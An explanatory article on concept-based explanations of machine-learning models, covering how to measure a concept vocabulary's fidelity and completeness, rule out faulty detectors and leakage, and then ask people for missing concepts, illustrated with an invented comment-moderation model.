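# Asking people for missing concepts when a concept-based explanation fails to predict a model's outputs

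## What a concept vocabulary is and how the procedure runs

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's outputs in terms that people already use, such as "has stripes" for an image or "contains an insult" for a comment. The approach took shape in the late 2010s alongside an older kind of explanation, which gives every pixel or word of an input a weight. Pixel weights are hard to read and describe only one picture at a time, whereas a term like "striped" can apply to a whole class of pictures. People usually draw up the list of terms in advance. If the list lacks a property that affects the model's outputs, the explanation will predict those outputs badly. One remedy is to show people the cases that the explanation gets wrong and ask what is missing.

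In an invented example, a website uses a model that either flags comments for removal or lets them through. The site's staff hold out 1,000 comments that were not used to train the model or fit any explanation of it, and the model flags 400 of them. The staff want to know what drives the flags, and they begin with the terms "insult", "profanity" and "threat".

Each term names a concept, a property of an input that a person can name and recognise. No one has a much more precise definition, and Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, say that giving one "is not easy". They instead list desirable properties: a concept should mean something on its own, and mean much the same to different people; its examples should resemble one another; and it should matter to the prediction. The three terms form the concept vocabulary, the list of concepts the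 staff may use in their explanation.

A concept detector determines whether a concept is present in an input. It can be a trained classifier, a script or a human labeller. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) used concepts to explain why some moves fail in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. They chose ten concepts, such as a skull to the player's left, for each of two screens. They wrote scripts to gather positive and negative examples, then trained classifiers that averaged 99.72 per cent accuracy. A detector for "insult" will be much less accurate, because people disagree about what counts as an insult, whereas the game's memory records where the skull is. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) say a detector should approximate how its end user understands the concept. They think crowdworkers'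 annotations will do for everyday concepts, but the person who proposed a specialised concept may have to supply the examples.

The last piece is the surrogate, a simple model that predicts the explained model's output from the concept values alone. Let f(x) be the model's output on comment x, with 1 for a flag and 0 for none, and let c(x) be the three detectors' yes-or-no answers. The surrogate is a function s, chosen so that s(c(x)) equals f(x) as often as possible. Three yes-or-no answers allow only 2³ = 8 combinations, so the surrogate here is a table with eight rows and one prediction per row. Two comments in the same row get the same prediction, even if they differ in other ways. If the model flags one and passes the other, the surrogate will be wrong about one of them however it is fitted. Separating them requires correcting a concept value or adding a concept.

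The surrogate's fidelity is how often it reproduces the model's outputs on unseen comments, and the gap is the model behaviour it fails to predict. A missing concept is a property that affects the model's output but that the current vocabulary cannot express.

### Finished models and concept bottleneck models

The staff explain the existing comment model without changing it. Another line of work builds the concepts into the model from the start. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks in two parts, one that predicts concept values from the input and another that predicts the label from those values alone. They tried this on 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The constraint reduced accuracy little, if at all. Their best bottleneck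 model for birds named the wrong species in 19.9 per cent of test photographs, against 17.5 per cent for a standard network of the same design. On the x-rays, the bottleneck model did slightly better than the standard network. The main attraction is that a user can overwrite a concept value and see how the prediction changes. For example, a radiologist who sees that a "bone spur" is an artefact can correct it and get a new grade.

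In a bottleneck model, only concepts in the vocabulary are meant to influence the prediction, so leaving out a relevant property should cause mistakes about the label. A finished model still uses the missing property, but the explanation omits it. Koh and colleagues suggest that a bottleneck model with an incomplete vocabulary could have a side channel directly from the input to the label. However, when a user changes a concept, its original value may then still affect the label through the side channel.

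The boundary between the two settings is blurred in practice. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes several methods for turning a trained network into a bottleneck model, one of which converts a single layer using a small set of concept-labelled examples. But the result is a new model, and an explanation of it applies to the original only to the extent that their outputs agree.

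Bottlenecks may also fail to work as intended. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) states the objection more strongly in its title. The bird models of Koh and colleagues show one way for other information to get through the bottleneck. In two of their three training schemes, the second part of the network receives numerical scores instead of yes-or-no answers. The difference between a wing-colour score of 1.7 and one of 2.1 can carry information about the photograph that has nothing to do with wing colour. This is called leakage, and it can also affect surrogates. A surrogate that works from raw scores may predict the model's outputs well because of this extra information rather than the named concepts.

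### Why the vocabulary comes first

The best-known method for finished models is TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced for image classifiers. Suppose an analyst wonders whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" output. The analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer, that is, the internal numbers the network computes there. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector v. For each zebra picture x, with activations a(x), the analyst computes how fast the zebra score h rises as the activations move in that direction:

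S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

TCAV takes little effort to use. Thirty pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to find that arms mattered to the "dumbbell" output, and the network needs no retraining. But somebody has to think of a concept, such as stripes or arms, before TCAV can test it, because the method has no way to generate concepts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an interpretation will "unavoidably not cover all possible human concepts".

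Ghorbani and colleagues warn that "humans might fail to choose the right concepts to query". Their automatic method clusters image fragments, so it doesn't need a list of concepts from people. For a widely used image classifier, it found that the most important concept for the "basketball" output was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Of the 50 training pictures they inspected, 48 contained a jersey. An analyst relying on common sense might have tested the ball and the hoop, gotten respectable scores and stopped without testing the jerseys.

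In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) point out that ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores and still leave the predictions largely unexplained, because each score measures only one concept's relevance. They add that concepts suggested by people may encode confirmation bias. A concept that the model does not use can even pass the TCAV test. In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) imagine a model that responds only to an animal's colour, in a dataset where 90 per cent of the cats are white and 90 per cent of the dogs are black. The vectors for "cat" and "white" may then lie close together, which would make "cat" look relevant and give the analyst no sign that a concept is missing.

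### Two targets: the true label and the model's output

A vocabulary can be used to predict either the true label or the model's output, including its errors. The true label is whether a comment breaks the site's rules, as careful moderators would judge it. The model's output differs from the true label when the model is wrong, and an explanation of the model has to cover those cases too.

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a model that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. This was a mistake by the doctors' rules, but it was informative because the model often graded mild cases one step too high. An explanation of grade 1 would therefore have to include the aneurysm concept to predict the model's outputs, though it would leave the concept out to predict the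 doctors' diagnoses. The doctor the team consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the concept less weight.

In one of the bird experiments, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that in training each species always appeared in one kind of place. They shuffled the places for the test. The standard network had come to rely on backgrounds and got 62.7 per cent of the test birds wrong, against 48.2 per cent for their best bottleneck models. The 112 bird attributes are a sensible vocabulary for telling species apart, which is what birdwatchers use them for, but none of them describes a background. Koh and colleagues did not fit a surrogate to the standard network, but one restricted to these attributes could hardly predict outputs that depend on the background.

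Conversely, if the comment model flagged every comment with a swear word and nothing else, a vocabulary containing only "profanity" would predict its outputs perfectly. It would predict the moderators' judgements poorly, since a politely worded threat also breaks the rules.

What to ask people depends on whether the target is the label or the model's output. If it is the label, the question can be "What makes these comments unacceptable?", which people can answer from their own standards without learning anything about the model. If it is the output, the question becomes "What do the flagged comments share that the others lack?", and the answer may be something no moderator would defend. Published work does not always separate the two targets. Yeh and colleagues (2019) describe completeness as how well concept scores recover the model's prediction, but their formula measures agreement with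 the label. Koh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Cheng and Bernstein as a template for asking people, but in that experiment crowdworkers named differences between examples to help identify painters, deceptive reviews and popular jokes, which are all true labels. Its success makes asking people look promising, but doesn't show that they can name what drives a model's mistakes.

### The six steps

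Earlier papers have suggested asking people for more concepts when a vocabulary falls short. In 2021, Kambhampati and colleagues sketched a system that detects that its vocabulary is incomplete and then works with a person to find the missing terms. They were proposing research directions, and the explanation system in their case study only detected that the vocabulary was incomplete. Yeh and colleagues briefly suggest in their 2022 review that users could label additional concepts if completeness is too low. For the comment model, the procedure has six steps.

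1. **Measure the gap.** The staff run the three detectors, fit the surrogate on separate comments and compare its predictions with the model's outputs on the 1,000 held-out ones. They can report the result as fidelity or as completeness, which rescales fidelity so that 0 is a constant guess and 1 is full recovery of the outputs. Once the detectors exist, a computer does all of this.

2. **Check its cause.** A poor detector can produce the same symptom as a missing concept. Sreedharan and colleagues saw it happen. To explain why a move fails, their program lists every concept absent from the failing state, samples other states in which the move works, and strikes out any listed concept that is absent there too. An empty list means that the vocabulary is incomplete. With some of the less accurate detectors, however, the list ran empty because a detector had overlooked the right concept, and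 the team turned to a version that deals in probabilities. Software can run many such checks, but people have to relabel a sample of comments to find out how often the detectors err.

3. **Choose cases.** The staff need comments that display the gap, for example pairs that share a row of the surrogate's table and differ in the model's output. A program can pick them out. A person decides how many to show and in what arrangement.

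4. **Ask people.** This is elicitation: participants see the chosen comments, answer a set question and propose terms. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest giving them extra help, such as a map of the parts of the input that affect the output in question. The participants do the work here, and software can at most prepare the material.

5. **Test their terms.** Raw answers need sorting first. When Sreedharan and colleagues asked students who had just played two versions of the puzzle game Sokoban which concepts mattered to particular moves, six people supplied 25 distinct concepts for one version and seven people supplied 38 for the other. To get there the team had merged duplicates, set aside answers that described strategies, and dropped four that they could not make sense of. Many of the survivors still overlapped. (This was a first vocabulary, collected before anyone had measured a gap.)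 Each surviving term then needs a detector, which takes human labels or a script, and a trial on fresh comments to see whether it helps to predict the model's outputs. The trial itself is automatic.

6. **Measure again, or stop.** With a fourth column the surrogate's table grows from eight rows to sixteen, and the staff repeat the first measurement on comments that nobody has yet used. The computer supplies the new figure. Whether the remaining gap justifies another round of asking is for the staff to decide, and the answer depends on what the explanation is for and on what the last round cost.

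## Measuring how well the vocabulary predicts the model's outputs

The staff first choose a sample of comments, which determines what the result will describe. A surrogate that does well on a week of ordinary traffic may do badly on comments posted during an election. To explain how the model behaves in daily use, they should draw comments at random from those the site receives. They run the model on each comment and record the output. They also note the model's version and the score at which it flags comments, since changing either would change the behaviour they are trying to explain. They then run the three detectors on the same comments.

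Next, the staff fit the surrogate on one part of the sample and score it on the rest. With three yes-or-no concepts, they fit it by entering, in each of the table's eight rows, the output the model gave more often. Scoring on separate comments matters more as the vocabulary grows. Twenty concepts give 2²⁰ rows, about a million, so most comments would be the only one in their row. The table would then reproduce nearly every output in the fitting data but usually have no entry for a new comment.

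Here are invented results for the 1,000 held-out comments:

| Concepts present | Comments | Flagged | Let through | Surrogate's prediction | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 560 | 110 | 450 | Let through | 450 |
| Insult | 120 | 80 | 40 | Flag | 80 |
| Profanity | 130 | 45 | 85 | Let through | 85 |
| Threat | 50 | 42 | 8 | Flag | 42 |
| Insult, profanity | 90 | 78 | 12 | Flag | 78 |
| Insult, threat | 20 | 18 | 2 | Flag | 18 |
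| Profanity, threat | 18 | 16 | 2 | Flag | 16 |
| All three | 12 | 11 | 1 | Flag | 11 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | | 780 |

The surrogate matches the model on 780 of the 1,000 comments, so its fidelity is 78 per cent. A different sample would have given a slightly different figure. For a proportion p measured on n independent comments, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.78 × 0.22/1,000) = 0.0131. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95 per cent margin of about 2.6 percentage points, or a range from 75.4 to 80.6 per cent. To halve the margin, the staff would need four times as many comments.

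### Rescaling against a constant guess

A fidelity of 78 per cent sounds respectable, but a surrogate with no concepts at all could get 60 per cent. The model lets 600 of the comments through, so always answering "let through" would match it 600 times. Completeness is the share of the remaining distance that the vocabulary covers:

completeness = (780 − 600) / (1,000 − 600) = 0.45

The three concepts remove a little under half of the constant guess's errors. Rescaling matters most when one output is rare. If the model flagged 2 per cent of comments, a constant guess would be right 98 per cent of the time, and a surrogate with 98.5 per cent fidelity would have a completeness of only 0.25. Rescaling also enlarges the sampling error. A margin of 2.6 points on a 40-point range becomes about 0.064, so the range around 0.45 runs from 0.39 to 0.51.

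Many classifiers also produce a numerical score, such as a 0.83 probability that a comment breaks the rules. Exact agreement is then too much to ask, and the usual measure is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − Σ(f(x) − s(c(x)))² / Σ(f(x) − f̄)²

Here f(x) is the model's score for comment x, s(c(x)) is the surrogate's prediction of that score, and f̄ is the average score. Both sums are over the held-out comments. Explained variance is 0 if the surrogate always predicts the average and 1 if it predicts every score exactly. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 and the surrogate's root-mean-square error is 0.20, explained variance is 1 − 0.04/0.09, or about 0.56.

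A concept can increase explained variance without increasing agreement. In the table, the model flags 35 per cent of the comments that contain only profanity and 20 per cent of those with none of the three concepts. Most comments in both rows are unflagged, so the surrogate predicts no flag for either row. Deleting the profanity column would therefore leave agreement at 780. If the surrogate predicted each row's flag rate instead of yes or no, explained variance would be 0.31 with the column and 0.29 without it. Staff who only counted matches could discard a concept that helps to predict the flags.

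### The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues

The term "completeness" comes from Yeh and colleagues, who compute their score from the network's internal activations. They split the network f into an early part, which turns an input x into activations a(x), and a later part h, which turns those activations into class probabilities, so that f(x) = h(a(x)). Each concept is a direction in activation space, as in TCAV. The concept scores u(x) measure how strongly the activations for each part of the input, such as an image patch, point in each concept's direction. Scores below a threshold count as zero.

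If the concepts are sufficient, u(x) must contain everything about the input that the output depends on. Some function g should then be able to turn the concept scores back into activations that lead h to the same answer, so that h(g(u(x))) ≈ f(x). The completeness score η measures how close the best such g comes:

η = (sup_g P[y = ŷ_g(x)] − r) / (P[y = ŷ(x)] − r)

Here y is the true label, ŷ(x) is the class the network predicts, and ŷ_g(x) is the class that h predicts from the rebuilt activations. P is a probability over validation data, sup_g is the best value any g can reach, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. The score is 0 if the best g only matches random guessing and 1 if it matches the network's own accuracy. In practice, Yeh and colleagues train g as a small neural network with 500 hidden units. They leave h unchanged so that the score reflects the network under study, and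 because training g alone takes much less compute.

Yeh and colleagues tested directions found by an algorithm, not a vocabulary written by people. The algorithm searched for directions with high completeness, and a second term in its objective favoured directions whose examples resembled one another. They first tried it on artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels. For each direction, participants looked at ten examples and picked the shape they shared. Participants identified all five relevant shapes with this method, compared with an average of 3.9 with the next best. On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the method also reached higher completeness than the other methods tested.

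The third experiment used a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90 per cent accuracy. Four directions gave a completeness of 0.97. Two corresponded to mostly negative phrases and two to mostly positive ones. When the team appended five phrases from the harshest group to every test review, the network's average score fell from 0.516 to 0.103, which shows that the phrases affected its outputs. A short list of named concepts probably won't reach 0.97, because the search optimised completeness directly and numerical concept scores allow leakage.

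### What the score compares

Because y is the true label, η compares the reconstruction's accuracy with the network's, so the 0.97 also does not measure how often the two agree on individual reviews. If random guessing is right half the time, a completeness of 0.97 means the reconstruction's accuracy is 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4, or 88.8 per cent. The network is then wrong on 10 per cent of reviews and the reconstruction on 11.2 per cent. They disagree on anywhere from 1.2 per cent of reviews, if their errors overlap as much as possible, to 21.2 per cent, if their errors never coincide. The true figure is probably near the low end, since both use the same h, but it cannot be determined from the score.

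The 2020 conference paper, its later revision and the 2022 review by Yeh and colleagues all use the true label. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, replace the label with the model's output. The numerator then becomes fidelity minus r, and the denominator becomes 1 − r because the model always agrees with itself. Setting r to the constant guess's 0.6 gives the 0.45 in the comment example.

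One of their experiments shows why accuracy is a poor substitute for agreement with a model's outputs. They trained two standard classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest, on photographs that experts had labelled with 64 concepts. Both reached 87 per cent accuracy. Yet "tail", "torso" and "leg" were more common in the pictures the forest classified as cats, while "eye" was more common in those the regression classified as cats. An explanation scored only on true labels could suit both models equally well and miss this difference.

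The choice of r also needs to be reported, because it changes the completeness score even when the surrogate stays the same. Yeh and colleagues use random prediction, which would match the comment model half the time if both outputs were equally likely to be guessed. Completeness would then be (0.78 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.56 instead of 0.45. Always guessing the more common output is a stricter baseline when one output is more common than the other.

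### Concepts that only work together

Completeness can be 0 even when every concept in the vocabulary matters to the model. Yeh and colleagues imagine a model whose input consists of m yes-or-no features, each present half the time and independent of the rest. The model outputs 1 if an odd number of them are present and 0 otherwise, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) rule. A vocabulary with all m features predicts every output, so its completeness is 1. If the vocabulary lacks one feature, its completeness falls to 0, because the output is 1 half the time whatever the values of the remaining features.

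This is a problem for anyone adding concepts one at a time. If two features are missing, adding either one alone leaves completeness at 0, and it rises only when both are added. TCAV may also overlook such concepts, because it measures how the output changes along one direction at a time.

Real models are unlikely to behave this way throughout. A conference reviewer of the paper by Yeh and colleagues called the example "pathological" and noted that an incomplete set of concepts usually carries partial information, which the score does reflect. Another reviewer pointed out that the score depends on the form of g and on the layer at which the analyst reads the activations. The form of an ordinary surrogate matters too. The eight-row table can represent any rule over three concepts, including XOR, but a surrogate that only adds up a weight for each concept cannot represent XOR. A full table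 is impractical for a long vocabulary, so the staff should try more than one kind of surrogate before attributing a low score to the concepts.

### A formula for one concept

For a single yes-or-no concept and a model with two outputs, nobody needs to train g. Feng and colleagues show that the best possible agreement can be calculated from averages. Write +1 for a flag and −1 for a comment let through, and likewise +1 or −1 for whether the concept is present. Then

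best agreement = ½ + ½ Σ |E[f(x) | c(x) = ℓ]| · P(c(x) = ℓ)

where the sum has one term for ℓ = +1 and one for ℓ = −1, and E[f(x) | c(x) = ℓ] is the average output among comments with that concept value. The formula follows from guessing the majority output in each group. If a group's average output is +0.5, the model flags three quarters of it, so guessing "flag" is right with probability (1 + 0.5)/2. An average of −0.5 makes "let through" equally reliable, which is why the formula takes absolute values. Weighting the two groups by their size gives the overall agreement.

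In the comment table, the detector finds an insult in 242 comments, and the model flags 187 of them, so the average output is (187 − 55)/242 = 0.545. The model flags 213 of the other 758 comments, for an average of −0.438. The formula gives an agreement of ½ + ½(0.545 × 0.242 + 0.438 × 0.758) = 0.732, which equals the direct count of matches, (187 + 545)/1,000. Rescaling this agreement relative to the constant guess gives "insult" alone a completeness of (0.732 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.33.

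The same calculation gives about 0.13 for "profanity" and 0.19 for "threat". The three figures add up to more than the vocabulary's 0.45 because the concepts overlap. Yeh and colleagues divide the total fairly using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a concept's contribution over every order in which the concepts could be added to the vocabulary. The shares are 0.26 for "insult", 0.05 for "profanity" and 0.14 for "threat", which sum to 0.45.

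Feng and colleagues also distinguish whether a concept is sufficient for an output from whether it is necessary, which a single importance figure can conflate. The model flags 77 per cent of the comments that contain an insult, so an insult is fairly close to sufficient for a flag. Only 47 per cent of the flagged comments contain one, so it is far from necessary. They show that completeness is built from figures like the 77 per cent, while a variant of TCAV approximates figures like the 47 per cent under restrictive assumptions about the network's last layer. A concept can therefore score high on one measure and low on the other.

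### Bounding what the concepts leave out

Algorithms that find concepts often learn to reconstruct the network's activations from them. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, September 2026) showed that the quality of this reconstruction limits how incomplete the concepts can be, as measured against the model's outputs.

Let c(x) be the concept values and D a decoder that turns them into approximate activations. With RMSE for the root-mean-square difference between two quantities over the inputs, the result is

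min_s RMSE(f, s(c)) ≤ RMSE(f, h(D(c))) ≤ L · RMSE(a, D(c))

The left-hand side is the error of the best possible surrogate. The first inequality holds because decoding the concepts and passing the result through h is itself a surrogate, so its error can't be lower than the best one's. The second inequality requires h to be Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that a change in the activations changes the output by at most L times as much. The proof also assumes numerical outputs, such as class scores, and finite errors, all measured over the same distribution of inputs. If the reconstruction is perfect, the concepts are complete even without the Lipschitz condition.

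Suppose a model's scores have a standard deviation of 4, L is 2 and the reconstruction error is 1. The best surrogate's error is then at most 2, so its explained variance is at least 1 − 4/16 = 0.75. The actual explained variance may be much higher. When Kůr and colleagues tested five kinds of reconstruction on a standard image classifier, the output error was about a quarter of the bound at one layer and a tenth at another. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affected the output. In the example above, an error of a quarter of the bound would mean an explained variance of 0.98.

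When people write the vocabulary, the result can give reason to trust it but cannot show that a concept is missing. The staff could fit a decoder to reconstruct the comment model's activations from their three yes-or-no answers, but the reconstruction would be very poor. This would not be evidence of a missing concept, since activations can carry plenty of information that doesn't affect the output. Fitting a surrogate directly to the outputs is simpler and more informative. Kůr and colleagues also caution that their guarantees do not show whether the concepts mean anything to a person.

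### Groups that an average can hide

Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 comments contain a coded slur that no detector picks up, and that the model flags all 60. These comments all fall in the first row of the table, where the surrogate predicts "let through", so it gets every one of them wrong. It matches the model on 780 of the other 940 comments, or 83 per cent. The overall agreement of 78 per cent doesn't show that the vocabulary fails completely on one kind of comment.

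The effect can be even harder to see with many classes. Yeh and colleagues define a completeness score for each class and average these scores, weighted by class size, to get the overall score. If 50 classes are equally common and 49 of them score 1 while the last scores 0, the overall score is still 0.98, so someone who cares about the last class can't tell from it that the class scored 0.

The staff should therefore break their results down by the model's output and by the table's rows. The surrogate matches the model on 535 of the 600 comments that the model let through (89 per cent) but only 245 of the 400 that it flagged (61 per cent). The rows show that half of the 220 mismatches are flagged comments in which the detectors found nothing. The staff can also split the comments by language, length or section of the site. Neither class scores based on true labels nor the table's rows would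 separate these groups.

Within a group, plain agreement is easier to interpret than completeness. The model flags every comment with the coded slur, so always guessing "flag" would be perfect there and the completeness formula would divide by zero. Small groups also have large sampling errors. If the surrogate matched the model on 30 of 60 comments, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. No matches in 60 is much stronger evidence, since it makes a true rate above about 5 per cent unlikely. But staff who look through dozens of groups will find some with low agreement by chance, so they should check a suspicious group on fresh comments before asking anyone to explain it.

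## Checking that a missing concept is the cause

The comment surrogate disagrees with the model on 220 of the 1,000 comments. Missing concepts could explain these mismatches, but bad detectors, a badly fitted surrogate or a model that answers inconsistently would also produce mismatches. If one of these is the cause and the staff ask users what the vocabulary lacks, the users may spend their time proposing concepts that are already on the list.

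### Faulty detectors

Detector errors can make a complete vocabulary look incomplete. Suppose a model flags exactly those comments that contain an insult, half of all comments contain one, and the "insult" detector is right 70 per cent of the time whether or not a comment contains one. The best surrogate will match the model on 70 per cent of comments, for a completeness of 0.4, even though no concept is missing. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) allowed detectors this weak in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, where they kept the 168 of 170 concepts whose detectors were at least 70 per cent accurate on held-out examples.

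To test for this, the staff replace the detectors' answers with people's. Labellers read each comment and record whether it contains an insult, profanity or a threat. They should not see the model's output, because knowing that the model flagged a comment makes it easier to find an insult in it. Labelling a thousand comments for three concepts takes 3,000 judgements, so the staff may prefer to label a random sample of a few hundred comments.

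Relabelling only the 220 mismatches would take less effort, but it would overstate the improvement. Suppose hand labels for all 1,000 comments change the surrogate's prediction on 70 of them, repairing 45 mismatches and breaking 25 matches. Agreement rises from 780 comments to 800. Staff who relabelled only the mismatches would find the 45 repairs but miss the 25 new errors, and would report agreement on 825.

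So far the surrogate's table still has the entries that the staff chose for the detectors' answers. Sorting the same comments by their hand labels shows whether those entries are still the best ones:

| Concepts present (hand labels) | Comments | Flagged | Let through | Old entry | Matches | Best entry | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 580 | 80 | 500 | Let through | 500 | Let through | 500 |
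| Insult | 120 | 86 | 34 | Flag | 86 | Flag | 86 |
| Profanity | 110 | 65 | 45 | Let through | 45 | Flag | 65 |
| Threat | 50 | 44 | 6 | Flag | 44 | Flag | 44 |
| Insult, profanity | 90 | 79 | 11 | Flag | 79 | Flag | 79 |
| Insult, threat | 20 | 18 | 2 | Flag | 18 | Flag | 18 |
| Profanity, threat | 18 | 17 | 1 | Flag | 17 | Flag | 17 |
| All three | 12 | 11 | 1 | Flag | 11 | Flag | 11 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | | 800 | | 820 |

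Only the profanity row needs a new entry. The detector had responded to harmless words such as "cocktail" and missed misspelt swear words. With those errors corrected, the model flags 65 of the 110 comments in the row, compared with 45 of 130 before. Changing the entry to "flag" raises agreement to 820 and completeness to 0.55. The evidence for this change is weak, since 65 out of 110 is 59 per cent with a margin of error of about 9 points. Choosing entries on the same comments used for scoring also slightly inflates the table's scores, so 820 is best treated as an upper limit for this sample.

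### A surrogate that is too simple

No surrogate that uses only these three yes-or-no answers can beat 820, because the lookup table already makes the best choice for each row. With a longer vocabulary, the staff may have to replace the table with a weighted sum of the concepts, and the form of the surrogate could then be the cause of the failure. To check, they can fit a more flexible surrogate, such as a random forest, to the same concept values and compare it with the weighted sum on held-out comments. If the forest does much better, the vocabulary contained information that the weighted sum couldn't use.

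If the forest does no better, that is weaker evidence, because it may have had too few comments to learn from. The staff can fit it on a quarter of the data, then half, then all of it, and see whether agreement is still rising. If it is, they need more comments before they can conclude that the vocabulary is missing a concept.

In the example, 180 mismatches remain, and each has the same concept values as comments that the model treats differently. In 80 of them, the model flagged a comment with none of the three concepts, which suggests that some other property triggers flags. In the other 100, the model didn't flag a comment despite an insult, a swear word or a threat, so some other property, such as quotation marks or a friendly tone, may be preventing the flag.

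### A model that changes its answers

Some models, such as language models that pick their words partly at random, may flag a comment on one run and pass it on the next, and no concept can account for the difference. If the model flags comment x with probability p(x), the best possible prediction is right with probability max(p(x), 1 − p(x)). For 100 comments that the model each flags 70 per cent of the time, even the best surrogate will be wrong 30 times on average.

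The staff can measure this by sending the model a random sample of comments, say, twenty times each, and finding the share of answers to each comment that match the more common one. The average of these shares estimates the highest fidelity a surrogate could reach, though it comes out slightly too high with few repeats. Sending each comment only twice and counting how often the answers agree gives too low a figure. If the model gives one of two possible answers with probability p, two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². When p is 0.9, that is 82 per cent, but a surrogate could be right 90 per cent of the time.

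If the answers vary a lot, the staff can explain how often the model flags a comment instead of explaining a single output, since a concept may well affect that rate. The comment model in the example is an ordinary classifier that returns the same answer every time, so the staff keep all 180 cases.

A related problem affects models that always give the same output for the same input. Two comments in the same row may score 0.49 and 0.51, on either side of the cut-off for a flag. Many small differences in wording could explain this, and a person might not name any of them as a concept. Comments with clearly different scores are better evidence of a missing concept.

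### How leakage hides a gap

The figures above all come from yes-or-no answers, but most trained detectors first produce a number, such as 0.83 for "insult". Staff who gave these raw scores to a flexible surrogate might find that it matched the model on 930 comments and conclude that their three concepts were nearly enough. With yes-or-no answers from the same detectors, the number of matches was 780. Some or all of the extra agreement could be leakage.

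An experiment on true labels shows that a concept detector's scores can carry information about more than its concept. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used images of handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", but removed every four and five from the training and test data. Because neither concept was ever present, the concepts could not help to tell odd digits from even ones, and guessing would be right half the time. Yet a network that received only the two detectors' scores was right 69 per cent of the time.

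A detector's score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not a four", so it also carries some information about where the image lies among the others. The "four" score closely followed the main direction in which the images varied, and position along that direction alone was enough to tell odd from even 86 per cent of the time. The team had trained the detectors beforehand, with no reference to odd and even. Detectors for a surrogate are usually trained this way too, so training them separately does not stop their scores from carrying this extra information.

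In their other experiment, the team deliberately left out a concept. The label depended on three independent yes-or-no properties and was positive if at least two held. Someone who knows only two of the properties can be certain of the label when they agree, but has to guess when they differ, which is half the time. The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one. Predicting from the true values of two properties gave an AUC of 0.875. A bottleneck model with numerical scores for the same two properties reached 0.999, because joint training had pushed information about the third property into both scores. The model's performance therefore gave no sign that a concept was missing.

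*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage in a way that leads directly to a test:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the true label, c the yes-or-no concept values, ĉ the numerical scores, and H the remaining uncertainty about y. To study a model's outputs, the staff replace y with f(x). In practice they fit one flexible surrogate to the scores and another to the yes-or-no values, and compare them on held-out comments. Other measures exist, including the two in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a synthetic benchmark. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that a large difference may mean the concepts are irrelevant to the task or need refining with experts' help.

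Some of the difference may be legitimate, because a high "insult" score might reflect a vicious insult and a low one a mild jibe, and people can tell these apart. If so, the vocabulary needs a concept for severity. To check, the staff can have people grade a sample of insults as mild or severe and see whether the grades restore the lost agreement.

Yes-or-no values can also leak information beyond the named concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount about the digit images. Detector errors can leak information too. If the profanity detector also responds to comments written in capitals, a surrogate can learn something about capitals from the profanity values. Hand labels remove that information, so agreement may fall when the staff substitute them, and the lower figure is then the better measure of how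 well the named concepts predict the model's outputs.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that bottleneck models need some leakage to predict true labels well, because concept lists are nearly always incomplete in practice. With only 22 bird concepts, a model that also had 500 unnamed variables identified 73.3 per cent of test photographs, compared with 47.6 per cent for a model designed to keep leakage out. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.31 of their five most heavily weighted concepts, about as many as two low-leakage models trained from different random starts.

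This is a good argument for leakage in a model built to identify birds, but in a surrogate, leakage hides what the staff want to measure. Because the weights match, an analyst who compared only the weights would not know that one model had a large additional source of information.

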